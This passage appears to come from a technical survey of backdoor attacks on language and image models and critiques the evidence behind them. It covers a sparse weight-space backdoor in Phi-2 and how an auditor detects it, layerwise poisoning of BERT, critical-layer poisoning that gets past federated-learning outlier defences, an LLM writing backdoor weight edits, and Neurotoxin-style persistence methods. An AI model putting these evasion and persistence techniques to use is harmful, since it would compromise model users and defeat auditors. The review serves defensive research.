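*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a backdoor that changed 6,092 of the roughly 2.78 billion weights in Phi-2, a Microsoft language model, or 0.0002%. At each step, the method finds the row of weights to which the backdoor loss is most sensitive and changes it slightly. The loss has no penalty for changing the model's behaviour on clean inputs. After 300 steps, which took 332 seconds, the model produced a short marker word in response to the trigger. The test counted as a success if the marker appeared in one generated answer, so it did not measure the attack success rate. An attempt to make Phi-2 produce a longer, structured request failed after 10,000 steps.

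To measure side effects, Tanveer compared the clean and edited models' next-token predictions on eight fixed prompts. A model passed if its average KL divergence was below 0.01 on every prompt. For Phi-2, the mean was 0.000015 and the highest prompt average was 0.000044. The other models did much worse:

| Model | Mean KL divergence | Same top token | Backdoor worked in the tested copy |
|---|---|---|---|
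| Phi-2 | 0.000015 | 100% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.0025 | 98.2% | No |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.124 | 90.8% | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.133 | 87.3% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.224 | 83.6% | No |
| GPT-2 | 0.926 | 60% | Yes |
| Phi-4-mini | 4.678 | 80% | Yes |

Only Phi-2 passed, which shows that a working backdoor can have very small measured side effects, but not that this method usually achieves them. Model size cannot fully explain the results. GPT-2 is much smaller than Phi-2, but Phi-4-mini is larger than Phi-2 and did worst.

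Eight prompts are enough to detect broad damage, such as GPT-2's. Phi-2's predictions hardly changed on those eight prompts. Its mean KL divergence of 0.000015 implies that, on average, less than 0.3% of the probability moved between tokens.

The eight prompts are much less useful for ruling out rare failures. Even if they had been a random sample of ordinary use and none had shown a problem, up to 31% of ordinary prompts could still be affected, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 prompts without a problem. Because the eight prompts were a fixed set, they do not support even the 31% limit for ordinary use. The test also did not cover complete answers, performance on tasks, or near-trigger inputs.

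This gap matters more because the edit changed Phi-2's embedding matrix, which has a row for each token the model can read, and its output matrix, which has a row for each token it can write. If none of the eight prompts contained a token whose embedding row had changed, they could not have revealed that change, however large.

Tanveer also fine-tuned GPT-2 twice on the same text with different random seeds. The mean KL divergence between the two copies was 0.0566, about 3,770 times the figure for the edited Phi-2. But these are different models, and Phi-2 might vary less between seeds. Within GPT-2, by contrast, the backdoor caused a divergence of 0.926, about 16 times the difference between seeds and slightly more than the 0.862 caused by the harmless fine-tuning.

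### What the Phi-2 edit left behind

An auditor with a trusted copy of the clean Phi-2 could find the edit easily. Tanveer measured how much each row of a matrix had changed, then calculated how many standard deviations that change was from the average. Anything above 3 counted as an outlier, and the largest value was 226.

This number follows from how few rows the edit changes. If only one of n rows changes, its score is always √(n − 1), whatever the size of the change, so a smaller change would not have helped the attacker. Phi-2's embedding and output matrices each have 51,200 rows, and √51,199 is 226.27, the reported value. To keep every row's score at 3 or below, an attacker editing a matrix would have to change at least a tenth of its rows.

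Tanveer tried to hide traces of the edit in several models by capping the scores, spreading the edit over more rows, or making the change less concentrated in a few directions. None of the nine completed attempts produced the target output. Hiding the edit may still be possible, since each attempt ran for at most 5,000 steps and covered only a few settings.

In other checks on Phi-2, a test for changes concentrated in a few directions flagged one of the two edited matrices. Removing the least active 5% of rows eliminated the backdoor, but removing 1% did not. Rounding the weights to 8 bits stopped the exact marker from appearing. Tanveer also edited GPT-2 in the style of BadEdit and ROME, and the largest row score for that edit was 17. An outlier does not prove that a model has a backdoor, because harmless fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-3B produced a score of 14.1, while similar fine-tuning that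 added a backdoor produced 14.6.

For auditors without a clean copy, Tanveer built a scanner that tries rare tokens as possible triggers and looks for suspicious actions in the output, such as a request to run a program. The results on 22 models were:

| | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner gave the one backdoored model it failed to identify the same verdict as every clean model, "suspicious", so an auditor could not use that verdict to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The four successes are also a generous estimate of how the scanner would perform on new models, because Tanveer refined its rules on these same models and several of the backdoored ones were closely related.

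The backdoored Phi-2 was not among the five. The scanner gives its strongest verdict only to outputs that contain an action. The edited GPT-2's target output was not an action, and the scanner rated it only "suspicious". It would probably have given the Phi-2 backdoor, which only writes a marker word, the same verdict as a clean model.

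## Choosing which layers to change

An attacker who confines a backdoor to part of a network has to choose how deep to put it. A change to an early layer can disturb features that many behaviours share. It also passes through all the later layers, which can amplify it or cancel it out. The effect of a change to the last layer is much easier to predict, because only the step that produces the logits follows it. But researchers often say that fine-tuning changes late layers most, and if so, a backdoor there may not survive further training by a user.

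### Does fine-tuning mostly change the late layers?

The claim that fine-tuning mainly affects the top layers comes largely from work on BERT. *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* (2019) reports that resetting the lower or middle third of a fine-tuned model's layers to their original weights did not greatly harm its performance, and that the top third mattered more. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, also found that fine-tuning mainly affected the top layers, except that learning to parse grammar changed most of the model. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) reports that the lower layers also change, though less than the higher ones, and that even the higher layers stay close to the original.

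Newer results for larger language models are mostly consistent with this. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured how far fine-tuning moved the attention weights in each layer of OLMo2-13B. The L2 distance was about 0.05 in the early layers and just over 0.10 in the last. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) describes the same pattern of larger changes in later layers across many models.

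There are exceptions. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025), the input embeddings, at the very start of the network, and the output matrix changed most. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed both the bottom and the top layers much more than a form of distillation did. The size and location of the changes also depend on the user's training method. On reasoning tasks, *NormTune* (2026) found that full fine-tuning changed the weights far more than LoRA and similar methods, which train small add-on matrices, and the gap was widest in the early layers. A backdoor in the early layers should therefore be more likely to survive LoRA than full fine-tuning.

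Some studies measure changes in each layer's output instead of its weights, which exaggerates the role of late layers because their output also reflects changes in earlier layers. In *Not How Many, But Which* (2026), most of the trained parameters were in lower layers, yet the model's predictions diverged most in later ones. The layers that change most are not necessarily the most useful to train. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the upper-middle layers of OLMo2-7B, it solved 37.5% of a set of maths problems, compared with 28% when they trained every layer with LoRA.

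An attacker can therefore expect ordinary supervised fine-tuning to move late weights further, but cannot count on early weights staying put.

### Moving a backdoor into the lower layers

Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, tried to make use of differences in how much fine-tuning erases a backdoor from each layer. Their attacker releases a poisoned BERT, which a user then fine-tunes on clean data. Ordinary poisoning computes its loss from the last layer's output. They argue that this mainly changes the upper layers, where the user's fine-tuning will do the most to erase the backdoor.

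Their remedy is to compute a loss at every layer. A single shared classifier reads the output of each layer i, which is hᵢ for a clean text and ĥᵢ for the same text with the trigger:

total loss = Σᵢ [loss(ĥᵢ, attacker's label) + loss(hᵢ, correct label)]

(The printed formula has hᵢ and ĥᵢ the wrong way round.) Suppose a three-layer model gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.5 after each of the first two layers and 0.98 after the third. The ordinary backdoor loss is only 0.02, so training can reduce it very little further. The layerwise loss is 0.69 + 0.69 + 0.02 = 1.40, and training can reduce it much only by making the lower layers respond to the trigger as well.

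The table shows the results after the user's fine-tuning. A clean BERT fine-tuned in the same way had 92.5% accuracy on SST-2 and 93.5% on IMDB, and inserting the trigger produced the attacker's label about 9% of the time.

| Attacker's data | User's data | ASR, ordinary | ASR, layerwise | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, layerwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 12.0% | 56.5% | 90.4% | 89.5% |
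| IMDB | SST-2 | 14.4% | 51.0% | 90.4% | 90.5% |
| IMDB | IMDB | 17.7% | 44.0% | 90.9% | 88.6% |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 11.0% | 15.0% | 89.9% | 90.0% |

Fine-tuning nearly erased the ordinary backdoor but usually only weakened the layerwise one. The layerwise ASR in the last row is low partly because IMDB reviews are long and each contained only one trigger. With ten triggers per review, it rose from 15.0% to 55.7%. Layerwise poisoning reduced clean accuracy by up to 2.3 points more than ordinary poisoning did, and every poisoned model was at least 2 points less accurate than the clean one.

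The advantage depends on the user's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In these tests, it was five times the attacker's. When the two rates were equal, all the backdoors survived. The ordinary backdoor fell below 50% when the user's rate was three and a half times the attacker's.

Li, Song and colleagues also checked which layers still carried the backdoor after fine-tuning. The lower layers' outputs still led to the attacker's label on triggered texts, and the effect faded only in the top few layers. This supports their explanation, but the layerwise loss also trains the backdoor many times over, and a stronger backdoor might have survived better at any depth. Applying the same repeated loss to the upper layers alone would have separated the effect of depth from that of repeated training.

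### Backdoor-critical layers

An attacker can also look for the layers that a backdoor depends on. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, train a clean model, then train a copy of it on poisoned data. They replace one layer of the poisoned model at a time with its clean counterpart and record how far the ASR falls. They then copy poisoned layers into the clean model, starting with those whose replacement lowered the ASR most, until the clean model's ASR reaches a set share of the poisoned model's. The copied layers are the backdoor-critical ones.

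One layer was enough for the backdoor in a small image classifier. ResNet-18 needed between 4 and 10 of its 62 layers, depending on the training settings, counting each separate set of weights or biases as a layer. The share of layers that were critical also depended on the trigger. It was 7% for a photo filter, 9% for a fixed pattern and 41% for a trigger that varied from image to image. Critical layers tended to be late ones, but not always the last. In BERT, attention weights in the layers near the output were critical, but the final classification layer was not.

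Their attack uses these layers to get past a federated-learning server that rejects unusual updates. Such servers often measure the squared distance between updates, which adds up across layers. If poisoning moves each of 62 layers one unit away from where honest training would have put it, the squared distance is 62. If the attacker keeps only 5 poisoned layers and takes the other 57 from honest training, the squared distance falls to 5. The attacker takes those 57 layers from an average of several honestly trained models, which tends to be closer to the centre than any single honest update.

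MultiKrum and FLAME are defences that reject outlying updates. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where one of the ten devices in each round is malicious and all devices hold similar data.

| Defence | Layers poisoned | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates accepted | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | All | 0.0% | 44.4% | 3.2% | 79.9% |
| MultiKrum | Critical only | 94.4% | 34.0% | 95.2% | 78.2% |
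| FLAME | All | 0.2% | 73.0% | 3.3% | 78.8% |
| FLAME | Critical only | 99.0% | 58.8% | 89.4% | 75.9% |

Both defences accepted the malicious updates more often than the honest ones. The attack also reduced clean accuracy in these results, although Zhuang and colleagues state that it does not. The defences rejected almost every update that poisoned all the layers, so the accuracy in those rows is roughly that of an unattacked model. Accuracy under the critical-layer attack was 1.7 and 2.9 points lower. With a larger classifier (VGG-19) and data that differed more between devices, the gap under FLAME was 6 points.

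In a control experiment, the attacker poisoned the same number of layers but chose them at random from the non-critical ones. FLAME still accepted 98.5% of the updates, but the ASR was 3.4% on VGG-19 and 46.5% on ResNet-18, compared with 83.9% and 89.9% for critical layers. Changing only a few layers was enough to get the update accepted, but the backdoor worked much better when those layers were critical. When the attacker instead penalised the distance moved by the whole model, MultiKrum rejected every update at all three penalty strengths. Against FLAME, the lightest penalty gave an ASR of 94.1%, slightly higher than poisoning only the critical layers.

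Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, point out that poisoned layers were trained to work with the outputs of other poisoned layers, so transplanting a few of them into another model often harms both clean accuracy and the backdoor. They briefly retrain the transplanted layers while freezing the rest. On VGG-19 with MultiKrum, this gave an ASR of 88.1% and a clean accuracy of 82.2%, compared with 56.8% and 69.4% for the earlier attack. But Zhuang and colleagues had reported an average ASR of 75.9% in a similar test, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

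### Edits written by a language model

In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, published in November 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues let a language model choose where to edit. They asked DeepSeek Flash to edit the weights of three small open models (0.8 to 3 billion parameters) so that positive reviews containing a trigger would be classified as negative. It did this in 18 sessions, half using film reviews from IMDb and half using business reviews from Yelp. In 17 of them, the final edit was in the last layer.

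They then tested each edited model on positive and negative reviews. In the table, "near-trigger errors" means the largest increase in wrong answers for either type of review across four kinds of near-trigger input.

| Edited using | Tested on | ASR | Change in clean accuracy | Near-trigger errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | IMDb | 98.6% | +0.02 points | +3.7 points |
| IMDb | Yelp | 98.1% | +0.09 points | +3.1 points |
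| Yelp | Yelp | 99.8% | +0.56 points | +3.6 points |
| Yelp | IMDb | 97.0% | +0.35 points | +9.9 points |

The backdoor transferred well, but edits made with the shorter Yelp reviews leaked much more on IMDb. An auditor who tested near-triggers only on Yelp would have missed most of that leakage.

Gains and losses in clean accuracy again partly cancel when averaged. On clean reviews of the kind not used for editing, the edited Llama models' accuracy fell by only 0.09 points on average, but about 46 predictions changed in each set of roughly 4,090 reviews. The 4.7-point rise in clean accuracy in one session with Qwen3.5-0.8B is also a side effect.

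The trigger was easier to distinguish from the near-triggers at the last layer. They all used the same symbol, so early layers represented them almost identically, but by the last layer attention had brought in the surrounding context. In one session, the difference between the trigger and the near-triggers was up to 5 times a reference difference at the input and 60 times at the end. The last layer also suited the task, because the backdoor only had to make one word more likely than another. Rank-one editing of facts, by contrast, usually targets middle layers. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek Flash may also have learned about model editing in training.

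### Is there a trade-off between early and late layers?

These studies don't firmly support a simple rule of editing late layers to limit side effects and early layers for persistence, because the evidence about side effects is thin. The only edit outside the last layer was in a middle layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B. That model's score on 512 maths problems fell by 6.25 points, with 50 correct answers lost and 18 gained, while the other five Qwen edits changed the score by between −3.7 and +1.2 points. Liu, Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that last-layer edits are much cleaner. But the result comes from a single session, and that session's near-trigger errors in the domain used for editing were slightly below average. No session ended with an edit in an early layer, so early layers can't be compared.

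The second half is based mainly on layerwise poisoning of BERT. The edits in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* are "persistent" only in that they survive saving and reloading the model. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, malicious devices took part throughout training, so the results do not show how long the backdoor would last after those devices stopped. SDBA, a later attack on federated learning, is designed to make the backdoor last, but it selects both layers and parameters within them.

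Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, found evidence that the middle layers matter for implanting a backdoor. They fine-tuned chat models on poisoned data while freezing five layers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the layers whose outputs differed most from their neighbours' were roughly the 8th to the 14th. Freezing the five that differed most cut the ASR from 35.0% to 9.0%. But freezing the five that differed least also cut it, to 17.7%, so part of the benefit came from training fewer layers.

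The studies differ too much to show how the choice of layer affects side effects and persistence. They use different models, triggers and ways of implanting the backdoor, and none measures both for the same backdoor at several depths. A fair test would implant the same backdoor at different depths in separate copies of one model, match their attack success rates, compare their outputs on each clean input, and then fine-tune every copy identically.

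### What a reference copy offers a defender

As with the Phi-2 edit, a defender with a trusted copy of the original model can easily find a backdoor concentrated in one layer. In 16 of the 18 edited models, only one weight matrix differed from the original. The smallest of these edits changed its matrix by 0.29% relative to the matrix's overall size, which a rule that flags large changes could miss but an exact comparison would catch. Ordinary fine-tuning rarely changes only one matrix, so the pattern is suspicious. The defender can also restore the clean model exactly by copying the original matrix back, without knowing the trigger.

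This works only when the released model should match the reference. If the publisher has also fine-tuned the model, every layer may differ, and an attacker could fine-tune it to hide the edit. The defender could still check whether the size of each layer's change is typical of that kind of fine-tuning. A layerwise-poisoned BERT, for instance, might show unusually large changes in its lower layers, though Li, Song and colleagues did not test this.

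A federated-learning server is in a weaker position because honest devices also change the previous shared model, so it can only compare the new updates with one another. Zhuang and colleagues tested their attack against a version of MultiKrum that judges each layer separately. When the devices had similar data, the attack still reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 87.3% on ResNet-18 and 94.8% on VGG-19. On ResNet-18, the poisoned final layer stood out clearly, but the other critical layers differed so little from honest ones that the defence accepted them, which let the backdoor into the shared model.

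## Placing a backdoor in parameters that normal training rarely changes

Even when a federated-learning server accepts a malicious update, the backdoor usually fades once the attacker's devices stop taking part. Since 2022, researchers have designed several attacks to slow this fading by putting the backdoor in weights that honest devices rarely change. Avoiding frequently changed weights might also limit side effects, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the backdoor lasts longer.

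### Why backdoors fade

Honest devices keep training the shared model after the attacker leaves, and their updates gradually overwrite the weights that carry the backdoor. This happens even if nobody is defending the model, because training on their data moves those weights towards different values. Suppose an attacker raises one weight from 0.20 to 0.50, and the backdoor works while at least half of that increase remains. If honest training removes a tenth of the remaining increase each round, the backdoor fails after 7 rounds, or after 69 if it removes only a hundredth.

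Honest training changes some weights far more than others. A small share of the weights accounts for most of the L2 norm of a combined update. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) introduces an attack that avoids changing those weights.

### How Neurotoxin works

Neurotoxin adds one step to ordinary poisoning. The compromised device uses the last combined update to predict the next one, and finds the k% of coordinates with the largest absolute values in that update. It then trains on poisoned data as usual, but sets its gradient to zero in those coordinates before each training step. The table shows this for a model with five weights and k = 40.

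| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last combined update | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.05 | −0.60 | 0.01 |
| Attacker's gradient | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Gradient after masking | 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.10 |

Masking makes the backdoor slower to learn. A small training step lowers the backdoor loss in proportion to the sum of the squared gradient entries. Here masking cuts that sum from 0.55 to 0.14, so the step lowers the loss only about a quarter as much.

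The paper's text is unclear about which weights the attacker may change, because it describes the constraint set first as the top k% of coordinates and then as the bottom k%. Allowing only the bottom 40% in the example would leave the attacker just weights 2 and 5. The printed algorithm excludes the top k%, which fits the experiments, where k = 0 gives the ordinary attack. With k at 5%, the attacker can change 95% of the weights under the algorithm but only 5% under the other reading.

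The forecast is also imperfect because it comes from the few devices that took part in the last round. If the attacker was among them, the forecast includes the attacker's own changes.

### How long the backdoors lasted

Zhang, Panda and colleagues tested Neurotoxin on ten tasks: predicting the next word in Reddit posts with two language models (a small LSTM and GPT-2), two kinds of sentiment classification, and six image tasks. In most experiments, the server picked 10 devices per round from a pool of 1,000 to 8,000, and one of the 10 was malicious in each round of an attack that lasted 40 to 250 rounds. In every experiment, the server used norm clipping, which shrinks any update above a size limit.

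They measured persistence by lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack for which the ASR stays above a threshold, usually 50%. In their text, the lifespan ends at the first round below the threshold, but in their formula it ends at the last round above it. A backdoor whose ASR drops below the threshold and later recovers would therefore have a longer lifespan under the formula.

In one Reddit experiment, the trigger was the opening of a sentence about a racial group, and the attacker wanted the LSTM to complete it with an insult. The attack lasted 80 rounds.

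| Trigger length | Lifespan, ordinary attack | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Three words | 78 rounds | 123 rounds |
| Two words | 54 rounds | 93 rounds |
| One word | 32 rounds | 122 rounds |

The trigger words were common, so honest devices kept updating the weights that process them. This hurt the ordinary attack more as the trigger got shorter, while Neurotoxin lasted about as long with one word as with three. But 122 rounds is short compared with the 2,200 rounds of the longest simulations, so the attacker would need the operator to release the model soon after the attack.

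Neurotoxin helped most, proportionally, when the attack was short. With the three-word trigger and a 40-round attack, the backdoor's lifespan was 17 rounds for the ordinary attack and 70 for Neurotoxin. With a 100-round attack, the lifespans were 108 and 173 rounds. For another trigger, they were 159 and 173 rounds after a 100-round attack.

Neurotoxin's advantage also depended on the task. It raised the backdoor's lifespan from 116 to 279 rounds on CIFAR-10 and from 943 to 1,723 on CIFAR-100, but made little difference on IMDB reviews or with GPT-2, where ordinary backdoors already lasted a long time. Zhang, Panda and colleagues suggest that backdoors last longer on CIFAR-100 because each honest device has fewer images relevant to the backdoor. If so, persistence depends on how often honest devices train on data that conflicts with the backdoor, as well as on which parameters the attacker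 puts it in.

They also measured the curvature of the backdoor loss after the attack. This curvature indicates how easily later changes break the backdoor, which the curvature of the clean loss does not. For small random changes around a minimum, the expected rise in backdoor loss is half the variance of the changes times the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures along each parameter.

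| Task | Attack | Lifespan | Largest curvature | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 116 | 899 | 2,331 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neurotoxin | 405 | 210 | 668 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | Ordinary | 278 | 0.004 | 0.097 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | Neurotoxin | 416 | 0.002 | 0.027 |

The trace fell to less than a third of its original value on both tasks, but the backdoor's lifespan more than tripled on one and rose by only half on the other. Lower curvature is therefore consistent with the explanation but doesn't predict how much longer a backdoor will last. This isn't surprising, because honest updates are not random.

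### Side effects

Zhang, Panda and colleagues state that Neurotoxin had the same minor effect on clean accuracy as the ordinary attack. Their Reddit results support this, but not all their image results do. The table compares clean accuracy at the end of each attack. The "common" backdoors mislabel ordinary images from one class, and the "rare" ones mislabel unusual images that few devices have.

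| Task | Before attack | After ordinary attack | After Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, LSTM, three-word trigger | 16.65% | 16.49% | 16.47% |
| CIFAR-10, common | 67.5% | 65.16% | 62.34% |
| CIFAR-10, rare | 67.5% | 78.36% | 74.74% |
| CIFAR-100, common | 39.94% | 47.47% | 49.86% |
| CIFAR-100, rare | 39.94% | 46.36% | 49.79% |

Neurotoxin left the model about 3 to 4 points less accurate than the ordinary attack did on CIFAR-10, but 2 to 3 points more accurate on CIFAR-100. Accuracy before the attack is a poor baseline because the image models were still improving, and Zhang, Panda and colleagues report no control model trained for the same number of rounds without an attack.

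*SDBA* (Choe, Park and colleagues, 2025) did include that control for next-word prediction. At the end of the attack, the LSTM's accuracy was 16.00% with the ordinary attack and 16.09% with Neurotoxin, compared with 16.23% for the model that was not attacked. For GPT-2, all three figures were between 23.31% and 23.35%. These results support the claim, at least for average accuracy on this task.

### What weakens Neurotoxin

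If the attacker masks too many weights, too few remain to learn the backdoor. The table gives backdoor lifespans in rounds for three sets of Reddit triggers.

| Share of weights masked (k) | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary attack) | 44 | 78 | 124 |
| 1% | 131 | 120 | 302 |
| 5% | 197 | 123 | 235 |
| 15% | 132 | 22 | 51 |
| 25% | 49 | 4 | 24 |
| 45% | 6 | 1 | 16 |

Masking 15% tripled the backdoor's lifespan for one set and cut it by more than half for the other two. Zhang, Panda and colleagues expect attackers to find a good masking percentage by simulating training on a single device, which requires a sample of ordinary data.

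Random noise also shortens the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor. When the server added a small amount of noise to every weight, the lifespan fell from 70 rounds to 41, compared with a fall from 17 to 13 for the ordinary attack. The noise has less effect on the ordinary backdoor because honest updates already disturb the weights it uses, whereas they rarely change the weights Neurotoxin uses. Even with the noise, Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted about three times as long as the ordinary one.

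A sparsity defence reduced the Neurotoxin attack but did not stop it. The defence seems well suited to the attack, because the server applies only the largest coordinates of the combined update and discards the rest. One possible reason it fell short is that the attacker's own change can make a coordinate large even if honest devices barely change it. After averaging over ten devices, a change of 1.00 from one of them still moves the weight by 0.10, which may exceed the change in many weights that honest devices do use.

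### Does "rarely changed" mean "unused"?

A weight can receive small updates either because it has little effect on normal behaviour or because it already has the right value. If the earlier two weights, with clean-loss curvatures of 100 and 1, are both at their best values, the clean gradient is zero for both and doesn't show which is safer to change. Moving the first by 0.1 raises the clean loss by 0.5, while moving the second by the same amount raises it by only 0.005.

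However, honest devices will now push the first weight back strongly, because its clean gradient is 10, compared with 0.1 for the second. Neurotoxin makes a new forecast each round and may then avoid the first weight, but by then the attack has already disturbed normal behaviour. A backdoor that lasts has probably ended up in weights that have little effect on how the model performs on the honest devices' data.

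That data may not cover everyone who uses the model. If one user in a thousand writes in Welsh, weights that matter only for Welsh will rarely change, and damage to them would hardly affect average accuracy. An auditor should therefore test rare kinds of clean input separately.

In *PerDoor* (Alam, Sarkar and Maniatakos, 2022), the attacker watches the shared model over many rounds and changes only weights that vary little and contribute little to normal accuracy. The attacker checks contribution separately because a weight that rarely changes may still be in use, and estimates it by averaging the gradient of the correct label's score over clean images. About 4.0 million of the 9.8 million weights in the paper's CIFAR-10 classifier pass both tests.

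The second test may not work as intended because, as printed, it counts a weight as unimportant if its average gradient is below the average for its layer, without taking absolute values. A weight with a large negative gradient would therefore count as unimportant, even though changing it would strongly affect the correct label's score.

Alam and colleagues report that PerDoor was "10.5×" as persistent as a traditional attack, but this figure compares average attack success rates over 5,000 rounds, not how long the backdoors lasted. PerDoor also used a different trigger for each image, optimised to fool the model, while the traditional attack used a fixed cross. The optimised triggers persisted reasonably well even when the attacker did not restrict which weights to change, so part of the advantage comes from the triggers. Clean accuracy was almost the same as without an attack, but the tests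 covered only one dataset and one type of model, with similar data on every device.

SDBA first selects layers in which a backdoor works well, much like the search for backdoor-critical layers, and then decides how much to mask within them. In the LSTM, the backdoor lasted longest when Choe and colleagues masked 80% of the coordinates in the layer that feeds words into the model's memory and none in the layer that carries the memory forward. They write in their discussion that less masking helped in the first of these layers, which contradicts their figures. In GPT-2, the best attack changed only the first of the two matrices in each layer's feed-forward network and used no masking.

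The next table gives lifespans at a 50% threshold. Multi-Krum is the defence that rejects outlying updates.

| Model and defence | Neurotoxin | SDBA |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, norm clipping | 61 | 107 |
| LSTM, added noise | 25 | 25 |
| LSTM, Multi-Krum | 49 | 61 |
| LSTM, norm clipping and Multi-Krum | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-2, no defence | 391 | 565 |
| GPT-2, norm clipping | 423 | 561 |
| GPT-2, added noise | 188 | 380 |

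The ordinary attack on undefended GPT-2 lasted 355 rounds. Avoiding frequently updated weights extended that by only about 10%, while choosing one kind of matrix extended it by almost 60%. For this model, a weight's role in the network seems to matter more than how often honest devices change it. Choe and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's size makes it harder for honest updates to overwrite the backdoor.

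A more recent attack reduced clean accuracy much more. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) simulated four agencies training a model to detect crimes and accidents in surveillance video. One agency taught the model to treat incidents filmed in dim light as normal. That agency could change only the least-updated 5% to 25% of the weights, a restriction close to the alternative reading of Neurotoxin.

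When this agency attacked continuously, clean accuracy fell by an average of 7.5% under ordinary averaging, and the drop grew as the attacker changed more weights. An intermittent attack lowered it by 1.7%. The choice of weights may not be the main cause of these drops, because the malicious agency also held 38% of the training data and enlarged its updates, and the attack was not compared with one that could change any weight. The test set probably also contained incidents filmed in dim light, which would trigger the backdoor and account for part of the lost accuracy.

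Kaur and colleagues report two measures of how long the intermittent backdoor lasted. The ASR was above 25% in an average of 336 rounds after the attack, but it settled below 25% after an average of 120 rounds. The larger figure includes later rounds in which the fluctuating ASR briefly rose above 25%. A model without a backdoor would also miss some incidents in dim light, so an ASR of around 25% is not all due to the attack.

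### When later training uses new data

All these attacks assume that future updates will resemble past ones. If a keyboard model gains many users who write in another language, their updates may change weights that had barely changed for hundreds of rounds and overwrite the backdoor. This could happen even if nobody was trying to remove the backdoor, but new data that changes other weights might leave it intact.

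The Neurotoxin experiments do not include such a shift, because honest devices kept drawing on the same datasets after the attack. PerDoor provides some indirect evidence, since its backdoors lasted longer when the attacker inserted them into a nearly finished model than into one that was still changing a lot. Choe and colleagues also began their attacks only after the model had converged. Backdoors may therefore not last as long as they did in these tests if the model is still learning or has to adapt to new users.

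### Separating the backdoor from the main task

An attacker can also keep a backdoor from being overwritten by choosing a trigger that ordinary data does not contradict. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, EDBA. The attacker repeatedly adjusts an image trigger to make the model's outputs with and without it as different as possible, measured by cosine similarity, and then trains the backdoor using that trigger. A penalty keeps the weights close to those of the shared model.

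The test of EDBA's persistence used CIFAR-10 and the FLAME defence, with the malicious devices removed after 400 rounds. EDBA's attack success rate stayed high for over 1,000 further rounds, while Neurotoxin's gradually declined. Combining EDBA's triggers with Neurotoxin's masking worked better than Neurotoxin alone. But an optimised trigger may also cause a model with no backdoor to misclassify inputs, so a fair test would first measure the trigger's success rate on an unattacked model.

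*SPA* (2025) trains the backdoor to resemble normal features inside the model. *SPA* reports that the backdoor kept an attack success rate above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attack, while all but one of the earlier attacks in the comparison faded rapidly.

### How Neurotoxin fares in newer tests

Wang and colleagues also compared the attacks under six defences. Neurotoxin had an ASR of 95.2% without a defence and between 92% and 96% under five of the defences, but only 10.1% under norm clipping. EDBA's ASR was at least 99.7% throughout. The norm clipping result is hard to reconcile with the original Neurotoxin experiments, all of which used that defence. Different clipping limits could explain the discrepancy. Wang and colleagues also say their version of Neurotoxin updates only the top 5% of parameters. If their code does this, it changes the weights that Neurotoxin is meant to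 avoid.

*DOPA* (2025) reports that Neurotoxin's attack success rate was far below the original figures when the attack lasted 50 rounds, but that extending it to 100 rounds made the results consistent with those figures under clipping and added noise.

Few real attackers could take part that often. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, point out that if a server selects a tenth of its devices at random each round, a given device has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part five times in a row. An attacker with many devices needs only one of them to be selected, but if 1% of devices are malicious and the server picks ten, at least one malicious device takes part in only about 10% of rounds. Forty attack rounds would then be spread over about 420 rounds, and the backdoor would fade between them.

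When the attacker took part in only every second round, Neurotoxin's lifespan fell from 70 rounds to 51. Even this attacker took part far more often than one present in 10% of rounds. A small group of hospitals or agencies that all take part in every round, as in STAIN-FL, is closer to the original test conditions. Chen and colleagues found that under realistic conditions, several attacks became weaker or did more damage to normal performance. They recommend measuring stability and lost accuracy alongside the final ASR.

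The original success rates may also be too high. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *BackFed* that the Neurotoxin experiments used the same data to train and test the backdoor, so a high ASR could partly reflect memorised examples. They add that the image experiments redirected one class to another, while most studies send every class to a single target. Lifespans from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

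### A theory of which defences should work

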